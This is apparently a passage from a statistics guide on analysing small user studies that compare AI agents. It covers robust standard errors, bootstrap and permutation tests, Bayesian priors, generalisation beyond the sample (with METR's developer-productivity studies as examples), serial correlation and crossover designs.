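Mixed models normally assume that the residual variance is the same for every participant, but some people may rate erratically while others give nearly every turn a 5. *Evaluating two small-sample corrections for fixed-effects standard errors and inferences* points out that such differences distort the standard errors. It compares the Kenward-Roger method with cluster-robust standard errors, which do not assume equal residual variance.

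A cluster-robust method first estimates the average difference between the agents, then calculates the standard error from how far each participant's data depart from that average. It doesn't require a correct model of why one participant's turns resemble each other. Generalised estimating equations (GEE), a common alternative to mixed models, use the same idea.

With few participants, the basic robust standard error underestimates the uncertainty. In a balanced comparison of two agents, it is the square root of the sum of participants' squared departures from the average difference, divided by *J*², where *J* is the number of participants. The paired t-test divides the same sum by *J*(*J* − 1) instead. For the invented study, the robust standard error is √(2.42/64) = 0.194, compared with 0.208 for the t-test. With the commonly used normal distribution, it gives a p-value of 0.040 and an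 interval from 0.02 to 0.78, which makes an inconclusive study statistically significant.

The table shows how often each kind of z-test would find a difference between equally good agents in a balanced study, if the participants' differences follow a normal distribution.

| Participants | z-test, correct mixed model | z-test, basic robust standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 19% |
| 5 | 12% | 15% |
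| 8 | 9% | 11% |
| 16 | 7% | 8% |
| 30 | 6% | 6% |

The problem can be worse when each group receives only one treatment. In the simulations of *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, uncorrected GEE had a false-positive rate of 18.5% with six clusters, more than twice the rate of the uncorrected mixed models.

Bias-corrected robust standard errors enlarge each participant's departure from the average to allow for that participant's influence on it. According to recommendations collected in *Tuberculosis in Prisons*, uncorrected robust standard errors are too small with fewer than 40 clusters, and the usual advice is to avoid them below eight. With fewer than ten clusters, one source it cites recommends the Kauermann and Carroll correction if cluster sizes are fairly similar, and the Fay and Graubard correction if the standard deviation of cluster sizes exceeds 60%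 of the mean.

In the invented study, both corrections divide each squared departure by 1 − 1/8. This brings the standard error back to 0.208, and using a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom again gives the paired t-test. Robust methods are therefore useful mainly when the data are unbalanced or the residual variance differs a lot between people, and only with a correction.

### Resampling participants

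The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed data. In a study of agents with eight participants, the program draws eight participants at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the turns of each participant it draws, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual turns instead would treat them as independent, which is pseudoreplication.

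Suppose the eight B-minus-A differences in the invented study are −0.53, −0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.33. Their mean is 0.40, as required, and their standard deviation is 0.59. The bootstrap interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.78. It is almost the same as the interval from the basic robust standard error, and for the same reason, because resampled averages vary around the observed average with a variance of 2.43/64 rather than the larger 2.43/56. An interval of this width would contain the true difference in about 89% of studies with eight participants and about 85% with five. With five participants, there are also only 126 different resamples, however many the program draws.

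A parametric bootstrap simulates new ratings from the fitted model instead of resampling the observed participants, so it avoids the shortage of distinct resamples that comes with few participants. However, it depends on the estimated slope variance. If the fit is singular because that variance is estimated as zero, every simulated participant has the same preference.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran large-scale tests of bootstrap intervals while developing evalstats, a Python package that automatically chooses statistical methods for AI evaluations. The simulations covered pass/fail results, scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. For paired comparisons of 15 cases rated from 1 to 5, the ordinary bootstrap interval contained the true difference 91.3% of the time and the t interval 94.2%. A bootstrap designed to correct for bias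 and skewness did worse, at 89.3%. With pass/fail results, the ordinary bootstrap interval contained the true difference only 63% of the time.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 cases. One variant, which adds a little random noise to each resampled value, reached 95% coverage with 15 ratings, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew.

evalstats prints no statistics at all for fewer than 15 cases. This floor rests loosely on the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power. It would exclude the invented study if the analyst entered one average per participant and agent. If the analyst entered every turn as a separate case, there would be 240 cases per agent, and the package would have no way of knowing that they came from eight people.

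The evalstats package does not fit mixed models. Arawjo mentions them only as a possible extension of the package's methods for correcting the errors of AI judges. The package accepts repeated runs of the same case, which are structured more like turns within participants, but Arawjo leaves validating those intervals to later work. With 15 or more participants who all use the same agents, it is reasonable to average each participant's scores for each agent and then run evalstats. Arawjo describes a study of 24 participants and three interfaces as the same statistical problem as comparing three models on 24 benchmark items.

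### Flipping the signs

If the agents are equally good, and preferences for A are as common and as strong as preferences for B, each participant's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. A sign-flip permutation test therefore tries every combination of plus and minus signs for the observed differences and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

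With eight participants, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs. For the eight differences above, 28 of these combinations give an average of at least 0.40 in either direction, so the p-value is 28/256, or 0.11. This is close to the 0.10 from the t-test, although the sign-flip test does not assume a normal distribution.

With very few participants, such a test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. The most extreme result is that everyone prefers the same agent, and only two sign combinations represent it, all plus and all minus. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32 (0.0625) with five participants, 2/64 (0.031) with six, and 2/256 (0.008) with eight. Five participants can never reach 0.05, however strongly they prefer B and however many turns they rate, and six can reach it only if they are unanimous.

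The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks before flipping signs, has the same limits. The sign test is even coarser, because it counts only how many people prefer each agent. With eight people, a seven-to-one split gives a p-value of 0.07.

A t-test can be significant with five participants because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. Five differences are too few to check that assumption. The noise in each participant's average over 30 turns is nearly normal, but true preferences may not be normally distributed across people. For instance, most participants might hardly notice a difference while one strongly dislikes agent A.

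The permutation test is conservative and loses power when many differences are tied. In Arawjo's simulations with 20 cases rated from 1 to 5, its false positive rate was 2.2%, compared with 4.9% for the paired t-test. Over all sample sizes, its power was 43%, compared with 49% for the t-test. Ties are rarer when each difference is based on averages of 30 turns, so the loss of power should be smaller in a study with long sessions.

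The analyst has to flip the sign of a participant's whole difference. Shuffling the ratings of individual turns between A and B tests a different hypothesis, that the choice of agent makes no difference to anyone. That hypothesis is false if some people prefer A and others B, even when the average difference is zero. A test based on shuffling turns would therefore reject it about as often as the model without a random slope does, in roughly 29% of studies like the invented one.

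### Bayesian models and their priors

A Bayesian mixed model uses the same equation as an ordinary one, but also gives every unknown quantity a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The software combines the priors with the data to produce a posterior distribution. A 95% interval for the agent effect, taken from the posterior, contains the true difference with 95% probability, given the model and the priors.

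A Bayesian model has an advantage in small studies because it averages over all plausible values of the slope variance. An ordinary model uses a single estimate, which may be zero, and calculates the standard error as if that estimate were right. Suppose that the eight differences vary exactly as much as expected from noise alone. The ordinary model estimates the slope variance as zero and gives a half-width of 0.21. A Bayesian model with a fairly wide prior gives about 0.28, because eight people who seem to agree may still come from a population in which people differ.

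The price is that the prior on the slope standard deviation affects the answer, because eight people provide little information about it. The table gives results for the invented study under three priors. The half-normal distribution is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, and the larger its scale, the more disagreement between people it allows. (The calculation takes the residual standard deviation as known and uses a flat prior for the average difference.)

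| Prior on the slope standard deviation | 95% interval for the agent effect | Probability that B is better on average |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.2 | 0.07 to 0.73 | 99% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | −0.09 to 0.89 | 95% |
| Uniform over all positive values | −0.13 to 0.93 | 94% |

Under the first prior, the slope standard deviation is almost certainly below 0.4. This prior makes the interval a third shorter, and the interval excludes zero, although all three rows use the same ratings. The second prior happens to reproduce the t interval. With 80 participants and the same variances, the first two priors would give half-widths of about 0.12 and 0.13, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

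Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, used a Bayesian mixed model in a study of 48 people. Participants stated their beliefs about a data-analysis question, saw results attributed to an AI agent, and stated their beliefs again. For one question they saw a single, extreme result, and for another they saw several results from different but defensible ways of analysing the data. The researchers fitted the model with brms, an R package whose formulas resemble those of lme4:

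`outcome ~ condition + task + (1 | pid)`

Here `pid` identifies the participant. Each participant had one value per condition for each outcome, so the model could not have separated a random slope from the residual. The researchers set "weakly informed priors using pilot data" because they knew of no earlier research on the topic.

The main finding was that people who saw several results gave an extreme one 0.28 less weight, on a scale where 1 means adopting it completely (interval −0.41 to −0.15, posterior probability 99.9%). With 48 people and an effect this large, most reasonable priors would lead to the same conclusion.

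The evidence was weaker for other outcomes. Ratings of the mental effort caused by the presentation rose by 0.41 on a nine-point scale, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.80 and a 95.2% probability that the true effect is an increase. Almost 5% of the posterior lies below zero, so an interval that starts at 0.01 must cover 90%, which is the default for the brms function that tests directional hypotheses. A 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.88, and the study's interval for the same effect in standardised units does include zero. A different prior could change such a borderline result, and the main text reports only one set of priors.

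A small pilot is a good source of priors on the average rating and the residual, but a poor one for the slope standard deviation, which it can easily estimate as zero. A tight prior based on that estimate would carry the pilot's error into the main study, so the prior should stay wide enough to include substantial variation in slopes.

The rating scale helps to set that prior. On a scale from 1 to 7, no one's average difference between the agents can exceed six points, so a slope standard deviation of 10 is impossible and one above 2 would be surprising. A half-normal prior with scale 1 puts about 95% of its probability below 2. Before fitting the model, the analyst can simulate participants from the priors and check whether their preferences look believable.

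With five to ten participants, the paper should report the agent effect under at least three priors on the slope standard deviation, one tight, one wide and one in between. The analyst should choose the main prior before seeing the data. It also helps to plot the prior and posterior of that standard deviation together. If the two curves nearly coincide, the data have added little, and the width of the interval comes largely from the analyst's assumptions. In the invented study, the comparison would show that B is probably better on average, but that the interval excludes zero only under a prior that strongly assumes people hardly differ in their preferences.

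## Do the results hold for these participants only, or for people in general?

In the invented study, the interval from −0.09 to 0.89 applies to people in general. Suppose instead that a company is choosing an assistant for a support team of eight, all of whom have tried both agents. The decision concerns only these eight people, so the same 480 ratings support a much narrower interval.

The two cases have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, including the people and tasks it covers. For the company, the estimand is the average of eight true differences, one per team member. For a firm that plans to sell agent B to the public, it is the average difference in the population from which the eight participants came.

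### One estimate, two intervals

The estimate is 0.40 for both estimands, but its uncertainty depends on what would change if someone repeated the study. If the participants are fixed, a repetition would collect new turns from the same eight people. Their disagreement about the agents is then part of the average the company wants to know, so only turn-to-turn noise makes the estimate uncertain, and the variance is 2 × 1.44 / (30 × 8) = 0.012. If the conclusion is about a wider population, a repetition would involve eight new people with their own preferences, which adds the slope variance divided by eight, 0.25/8 = 0.031, to the variance.

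| | These eight participants | People in general |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimate | 0.012 | 0.043 |
| Standard error | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Degrees of freedom | 464 | 7 |
| 95% interval, 30 turns per agent | 0.18 to 0.62 | −0.09 to 0.89 |
| 95% interval, 120 turns per agent | 0.29 to 0.51 | −0.04 to 0.84 |

Extra turns narrow the interval for these participants. Four times as many turns would halve its width, but would narrow the interval for people in general by only about a tenth.

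The narrow interval is almost identical to the one from the model without a random slope. An analyst who leaves out the random slope therefore gets a reasonable interval for these eight people, and is wrong only if they use it to support a general claim such as "users prefer B".

If each participant had just one session per agent, even the narrow interval describes only how these eight people felt on those particular days.

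### When to cluster

Economists face the same choice when they decide whether to use cluster-robust standard errors, for example by grouping people by state. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the decision should depend on how the researchers sampled the groups and assigned the treatments. In their view, correlation within groups is not by itself a reason to cluster, and they reject many economists' habit of clustering whenever it makes the standard errors noticeably larger.

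Assignment is a reason to cluster when whole groups receive the same treatment. If each participant had used only one agent, different people would have rated A and B, and the analyst would have to cluster by participant even for a conclusion about these eight alone. In the invented study everyone used both agents, so the only possible reason to cluster is sampling. That reason applies if the population of interest includes people who are not in the study and the difference between the agents varies from person to person. The ratings provide evidence of such variation, but information about whether the conclusion is meant to apply to anyone else "must come from outside the sample", as Abadie and colleagues put it.

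An earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), illustrates this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 groups. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect is zero. Abadie and colleagues repeatedly sampled one person in a hundred at random from the whole population. Confidence intervals that ignored the groups contained the true average effect 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors were about seven times as large, so their intervals were far wider than necessary and practically always contained the true effect. If the 100 groups had instead been a random draw from 1,000, the sample could have looked exactly the same, but the clustered standard errors would have been correct and the others much too small.

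The choice can also matter a great deal in real data. In the 2022 version, Abadie and colleagues used census records of 2.6 million Americans to estimate how much more people with some college education earn. Clustering by state raised the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0269, but a new formula that accounts for every state being in the data gave 0.0035.

Some small studies lie between the two extremes. Suppose that the support team has 16 members and the company picks eight of them at random to try the agents. The variance is then a weighted average of the two variances in the table, and the weight on the smaller one is the share of the population that took part:

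0.5 × 0.012 + 0.5 × 0.043 = 0.028.

This gives a standard error of 0.17 and, with about 11 degrees of freedom, an interval from 0.04 to 0.76. The company could conclude that its team prefers B on average. (Abadie and colleagues derived their results for large numbers of groups, but this formula also holds for a small balanced study with random selection.)

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had to make this choice in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which evaluates AI systems. They wanted to know whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers first forecast how long each task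 would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow AI (136 tasks) or prohibit it (110 tasks).

When allowed to use AI, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

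The main analysis was an ordinary regression without random effects:

log *T*ᵢ = α + β AIᵢ + δ log *F*ᵢ + εᵢ

Here *T*ᵢ is the time that task *i* took, AIᵢ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F*ᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including the forecast adjusts for task difficulty, which makes the estimate more precise. Because the regression uses logarithms, exp(β) − 1 gives the percentage change in time. An increase of 19% corresponds to a β of 0.17, and the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.08.

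That standard error, called HC3, allows the noise to differ from task to task and gives extra weight to the residuals of tasks that strongly influence the regression, but it treats the 246 tasks as independent. Becker and colleagues explain in a footnote that they did not cluster by developer because they had not sampled developers at random and had assigned AI task by task. Under those conditions, the reasoning of Abadie and colleagues does not necessarily call for clustering. They add that clustering would be appropriate if the developers are treated as a random sample.

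The argument about assignment is sound, but the argument about sampling justifies the narrower interval only for a conclusion about these 16 developers. Becker and colleagues recruited them through professional contacts, online forums and GitHub profiles. Because this sample was not random, neither kind of standard error has a guaranteed meaning for developers in general. That is no reason to put more trust in the one that ignores differences between developers.

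In this study, the choice made little difference to the width of the interval. Standard errors clustered by developer gave similar results, with or without a correction for small samples. A bootstrap that resampled developers and then tasks within each developer gave somewhat wider intervals, probably in part because the differences between developers' averages already contain task-level noise and resampling the tasks adds it again. In the invented study, this bootstrap would give a standard error of 0.22 instead of 0.21.

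The lower end of the interval is so close to zero, though, that small changes to the calculation matter. The main analysis uses the normal distribution, but with only 16 developers, a t distribution with at most 15 degrees of freedom would be more appropriate. If the clustered standard error were the same size as the HC3 one, using 15 degrees of freedom would give an interval of about 1% to 41% for the increase in task time. With ten or fewer, which is possible when some developers do many more tasks than others, the interval would include zero.

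Separate estimates for each developer showed 12 of the 16 (75%) to be slower with AI, but each estimate rests on only about 15 tasks. Judging from the published interval, a single developer's estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.32 on the logarithmic scale, nearly twice the average effect. If AI slowed everyone by exactly 19%, noise would still make about five of the 16 look faster with AI. The observed split is therefore no evidence that AI affected developers differently, but the estimates are too noisy to rule out large differences.

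### Selection in the second METR experiment

METR started a new experiment in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The results, published in February 2026, cover more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), with intervals in parentheses.

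The change among returning developers, from 19% slower to 18% faster, is more than twice its standard error, assuming the two estimates are independent. However, only ten of the 16 developers returned, for $50 an hour instead of $150. METR itself considers the new data unreliable evidence of AI's effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

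METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase.

No choice of standard error corrects for this kind of selection. Suppose a quarter of the people the invented study is meant to represent refuse to take part because they don't want to give up agent B, and they would rate it 1.2 points above A. If the other three quarters prefer B by 0.40 on average, the average for everyone is 0.60. A study of 800 willing participants would give an interval from about 0.36 to 0.44, which is very narrow but excludes the true average of 0.60. In METR's case, the missing tasks limit even conclusions about these 57 developers, because the estimates apply only to tasks they were willing to do without AI.

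As one alternative, METR is considering randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI either for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part. The analyst would have to cluster by developer, and METR expects this design to have less statistical power.

Both experiments tested AI tools that newer ones have since overtaken, so neither result measures what current tools do for developers.

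### The developer with the largest speed-up

In March 2026, the blogger TFD re-analysed METR's published data from the second experiment, using a mixed model with a random intercept and a random slope for AI for each developer (*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, 2026). The estimated average speed-up was 7%, compared with 6% in a regression without these terms. The largest estimated speed-up for any one developer was 25%.

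The largest of 57 noisy estimates will usually be impressive, even if no one is exceptional. Suppose AI sped up every developer by exactly 7%, each did 14 tasks, and the times were as noisy as in the first experiment. If an analyst estimated each developer's effect separately, the luckiest of the 57 would typically appear more than 50% faster with AI. TFD added each developer's random slope to the average effect instead of fitting each developer separately, so its figure of 25% already includes shrinkage, which counteracts this exaggeration.

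A shrunken estimate still needs an interval, but TFD's post deliberately sets uncertainty aside and gives none. By a rough calculation with the same noise, the largest shrunken estimate would be about 25% faster if the true effects varied between developers with a standard deviation of about 0.19 on the logarithmic scale. The 95% interval for that developer would run from about 45% faster to 3% slower, so these data could not establish that even this person benefited from AI.

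TFD also found a speed-up of 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits METR's suspicion that developers withheld the tasks on which AI would help most. The support is weak, though, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly to bring out a larger difference.

Adding random slopes does not solve the selection problem. The model treats the 57 developers as a sample from a population, but that population consists of people like those who agreed to take part. The model includes no data on those who refused.

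### The case for studying a few people closely

Some researchers think the population average is often the wrong thing to estimate. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend designs in which a few people each complete a very large number of trials. They argue that many psychological theories describe processes within one person, so researchers should test these theories on one person at a time. A study of six people is then six replications of the same experiment, and its result is convincing if the same pattern appears in all six.

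Smith and Little point to a long record of success for studies with few participants. In the 19th century, Hermann Ebbinghaus tested only himself to discover how forgetting proceeds over time, and the finding still stands. Studies of vision often report data from only two or three observers, frequently members of the laboratory, yet Smith and Little see no sign in this field of the replication failures found in social and cognitive psychology.

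They also warn that an average may not describe any individual. If each person learns a task in one sudden leap, but at different times, average performance rises smoothly, and a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that people learn gradually. Similarly, an average difference of 0.40 between two agents could come from a population where half prefer B by 1.40 and the other half prefer A by 0.60.

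Vision research has advantages that evaluations of agents usually lack. Its measurements are precise, and its theories often predict exact quantities rather than just which condition will score higher. Its observers differ little from one another, because they are practised and researchers can adjust the brightness or contrast of an image until everyone performs equally well at the start. A rating from 1 to 7 is much less precise, and people's tastes differ in ways that practice may not remove.

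The eight participants in the invented study would make a rather poor set of replications. Each participant's B-minus-A difference has a standard error of 0.31, so it must exceed about 0.62 in either direction to be significant. If the differences are −0.53, −0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.33, as in the bootstrap example, three people clearly prefer B and the results for the other five are inconclusive. With 120 turns per agent and the same differences, four people would significantly prefer B and one would significantly prefer A. Here the extra turns are valuable because they provide good evidence that people disagree.

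Even a unanimous result supports only a limited claim about the population. Suppose everyone in a random sample of *n* participants clearly prefers B. If a share *p* of the population has that preference, the chance of this result is *pⁿ*. Setting *pⁿ* to 0.05 gives a 95% lower limit for *p* of 69% with eight participants and 37% with three. Vision scientists can generalise from three observers because they have other grounds for expecting people's eyes and brains to work alike, but there is no comparable reason to expect people to agree about a chatty assistant.

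Smith and Little accept that studying differences between people requires larger samples, and they regard small-sample and large-sample designs as ends of a continuum. Their strongest claims concern processes that should be the same in everyone. Which agent users prefer is a question about a population, so repeated results within individuals cannot settle it unless those individuals represent the users.

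### Volunteers, tasks and model versions

The results seldom hold for people in general. The first people to test an agent are often colleagues of those who built it, who know its strengths and how to phrase a request. Volunteers may be unusually keen on AI or, as in METR's second experiment, unusually willing to work without it. A random effect for participants accounts for chance differences between people, but not for a sample that differs systematically from the wider population.

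Larger studies have this problem too. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run experiments on how access to AI changes people's performance. The experts described 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110. Most used convenience samples, recruiting whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Smith and Little likewise object that the large samples in psychology over-represent certain groups, and that researchers rarely define the population they claim to describe.

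In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni observes that psychologists also clearly mean their conclusions to apply to stimuli, tasks and research sites beyond those in their studies, yet they routinely use random effects for people and seldom for these other factors. Yarkoni argues that this omission leads to sweeping verbal claims with little connection to the quantities they estimated.

A comparison of two agents typically uses one set of tasks, one wording of the rating question and one version of each agent. Random effects can account for the choice of tasks, but with only one wording and one version, researchers cannot estimate from the data how much the result would change with a different wording or version. They can either vary these features or limit their conclusion to the ones they used. "Eight of our engineers preferred version 2 on average when they used it to fix bugs" is a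 much narrower claim than "people prefer version 2" and needs less evidence.

Users also change with practice. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that safety studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they could use the same model after several more years of practice. A comparison between agents can have the same problem if one takes users longer to learn. New users might rate that agent below its rival in a short study but prefer it after a month. Recruiting more new users would make the short study's result more precise, but it wouldn't show whether their preference changes with practice.

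## What changes when turns and sessions follow one another in time?

The models so far ignore the order of the 30 turns in a session, but one bad reply can lower the ratings that follow. If agent B misreads a file at turn 12, an irritated participant may give a reasonable answer at turn 13 a 4 instead of a 5. Both ratings then fall below what the model predicts for that person and agent, and this similarity between neighbouring residuals is called serial correlation.

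The simplest description of it is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Each residual is a fraction φ of the one before, plus fresh noise. If φ is 0.3, turns next to each other correlate at 0.3, turns two apart at 0.09 and turns three apart at 0.027. In a long session this multiplies the variance of the average rating by about

(1 + φ)/(1 − φ) = 1.3/0.7 = 1.86,

so 30 turns count as about 30/1.86, or 16, independent ones.

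Some correlations last much longer. In *A note on the modeling of the effects of experimental time*, Baayen, Fasiolo and colleagues (2021) show data from one person who had to tell words from non-words. That person's reaction times were still clearly correlated 40 trials apart.

### What serial correlation does to the invented study

With φ at 0.3, noise gives each participant's B-minus-A difference a variance of about 0.174 instead of 0.096. A model that assumes independent turns accounts for only about 0.093 of that variance, slightly less than 0.096 because it also underestimates the residual variance a little. The excess is counted as variation in people's preferences, so the estimated slope variance is 0.25 + 0.174 − 0.093 = 0.33. This makes the estimated slope standard deviation about 0.58, while the true value is 0.5.

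The test of the agent difference is still valid because it depends on how much the eight differences vary in total, not on why they vary. The true standard error rises from 0.21 to 0.23, and the model's estimate of it is about 0.23.

A model without the random slope lacks this protection. Even if all eight participants had the same preference, so that the slope seemed unnecessary, the intercept-only model would still produce a significant difference between equally good agents in about 15% of studies when φ is 0.3.

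### Modelling the correlation and checking for it

An analyst who wants to report how much people disagree should model the correlation. In nlme, an older R package for mixed models, the call is

`lme(rating ~ agent, random = list(participant = pdDiag(~ agent)), correlation = corAR1(form = ~ turn | participant/session), data = ratings)`

Here `pdDiag` does the same job as lme4's double bar, and `corAR1` lets turns correlate within a session but not across sessions. If the correlation is AR(1), the slope standard deviation returns to about 0.5 on average, while the standard error of the agent effect stays at about 0.23. Because the sessions are long, the study has 464 pairs of neighbouring turns, enough to estimate φ to within about 0.09.

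Software limits the choice of model. Baayen and colleagues reported that, as of 2021, lme4 had no option for autocorrelated errors and nlme was very restrictive about random effects, which matters when participants share tasks. *Autocorrelated errors in experimental data in the language sciences* (Baayen, van Rij and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates that the R package mgcv can combine AR(1) errors with random effects for both people and items.

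To check for serial correlation, the analyst sorts the residuals by turn within each session and correlates each one with the next in that session. Repeating this for turns two apart, three apart and so on gives an autocorrelation plot. In 30-turn sessions, a true correlation of 0.3 between neighbours appears as only about 0.25, because the model has removed most of each session's average.

Raw ratings are unsuitable for checking autocorrelation because differences between people and agents make them look correlated anyway. Even for residuals, a flat autocorrelation plot is weak evidence that turns are independent. Thul, Conklin and Barr warn in *Using GAMMs to model trial-by-trial fluctuations in experimental data* that these plots assume a process that does not change over time, whereas people learn, tire and lose focus. It is therefore also worth plotting each participant's residuals against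 turn number.

### Does the correlation have to be modelled at all?

Language researchers have argued about whether ignoring serial correlation makes p-values too small. Baayen and various colleagues worry that it does, and recommend generalised additive mixed models (GAMMs), which can fit a separate smooth curve over time for each participant. Thul and colleagues reply that it does not if the experimenter randomises the order of conditions separately for each participant.

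In a persuasive thought experiment, they simulated 48 people with 48 trials each and no serial correlation, then renumbered each person's trials so that the residuals ran from largest to smallest. This made the residuals strongly correlated in time, but the estimates and standard errors did not change because trial number was not in the model. In their larger simulations, ordinary mixed models kept false positives close to the nominal rate when conditions came in random order. When each condition came in one block, the ordinary models had less power than GAMMs.

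Baayen and colleagues answered with a simulated blocked experiment in which 40 people's performance rose and fell over the session. The true effect of the condition was 2, but a model that did not account for the rise and fall estimated it as −4.39, with a standard error of 0.81. That model had only a random intercept for each person. By a rough calculation, letting the effect vary between people would have raised the standard error to about 6, making the estimate too imprecise to support a conclusion.

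Agent evaluations usually resemble the blocked experiment because a conversation has to stay with one agent long enough to make sense, so researchers can rarely switch agents at random from turn to turn. In this design, the participant slope protects against false positives, and shorter, alternating sessions can recover some of the lost precision.

### One session per agent

With only one session per agent, a deviation that lasts the whole session can't be distinguished from a lasting preference. The deviation might come from the participant's mood or from a wrong approach that the agent never corrected.

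Suppose session deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3. A participant's B-minus-A difference contains two of these deviations, with a combined variance of 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. Sessions would then account for 0.18 of the slope variance of 0.25, and lasting preferences for the remaining 0.07. About one person in 15 would have a lasting preference for A, rather than one in five. The 480 ratings fit both explanations equally well, and more turns in the same sessions would not help distinguish them.

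Medicine has the same problem when doctors want to know whether patients truly respond differently to a drug. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on personalised medicine, explains that researchers can identify individual responses only by giving each person each treatment more than once. Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, work out the statistics for such repeated designs. Adapted to agents, with *s* sessions per agent, a session variance of κ² and *m* turns per agent in total, the variance of the estimated difference is

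(τ² + 2κ²/*s* + 2σ²/*m*) / *J*.

Here τ² covers only lasting preferences, and σ² and *J* are defined as before. In this example, splitting the 30 turns with each agent into two sessions of 15 on different days would lower the standard error from 0.21 to 0.18 without adding ratings. If sessions did not deviate at all, the split would leave the standard error at 0.21.

The model then needs a term for sessions:

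`rating ~ agent + (1 + agent || participant) + (1 | participant:session)`

Each participant's sessions should have the numbers 1 to 4, so that no two share a label.

Repeated sessions make it possible to separate the two variances, but estimates from eight people are still imprecise. A test for lasting preferences with variance 0.07 would detect them in only about one study in eight. The repeated sessions also don't count as extra participants. If eight people each complete two A-B pairs of sessions, they supply 16 differences, and a t-test on all 16 would have 15 degrees of freedom. Araujo and colleagues show that such a test includes only part of the variance due to preferences, 7/15 in this example, so its confidence intervals for people in general are too narrow.

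### Which agent comes first

Practice and fatigue also make the second session different from the first, so four of the eight participants should start with agent A and four with agent B. Suppose everyone rates their second session 0.5 points higher because they have learned how to phrase requests. The B-minus-A difference is then 0.5 points too high for participants who started with A and 0.5 points too low for those who started with B, so the errors cancel in the average.

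They do not cancel in the standard error. The eight differences now vary more, and the standard error rises from 0.21 to about 0.28. A period term corrects this:

`rating ~ agent + period + (1 + agent || participant)`

The analyst codes `period` as −1/2 for the first session and +1/2 for the second. The term uses one of the seven degrees of freedom, which increases the interval's half-width from 0.49 to 0.51. If scores shift by 0.5 points between sessions, leaving the term out would increase the half-width to about 0.66. In this study, including the term narrows the interval if the shift exceeds roughly 0.15 points, but the researchers should decide whether to include it before seeing the data.

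Carryover, where the first agent changes how people rate the second, is harder to deal with. Suppose that people who have just used the weaker agent A rate B 0.4 points higher by contrast, while people who have just used B rate A 0.4 points lower. Everyone then rates B 0.80 points above A instead of 0.40, whichever agent they started with, so balancing the order does not help.

The data can't reveal the problem either. The usual test compares the two groups' summed ratings, which depend heavily on how lenient the people in each group are. In the invented study, it would estimate this imbalance of 0.8 points with a standard error of about 1.15. Discarding the second sessions would avoid carryover, but it would leave four people's ratings of A to compare with four other people's ratings of B, and that comparison has a standard error of about 0.61.

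Araujo and colleagues advise against adding a carryover term to the model when people have several sessions, because the simple version assumes that agent A affects a following session with agent B exactly as it affects another session with A. They recommend leaving enough time between sessions for the effects of the previous treatment to disappear. A day's break may be long enough for irritation or contrast effects to fade, but it won't erase what someone has learned about writing prompts, so participants should practise before the first rated session.

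### Three agents need six orders

With three agents, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB put every agent in every position once. But B directly follows A twice and never directly follows C, so any carryover from A to the next agent affects only B. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* defines a design as balanced for carryover when each treatment directly precedes every other treatment equally often.

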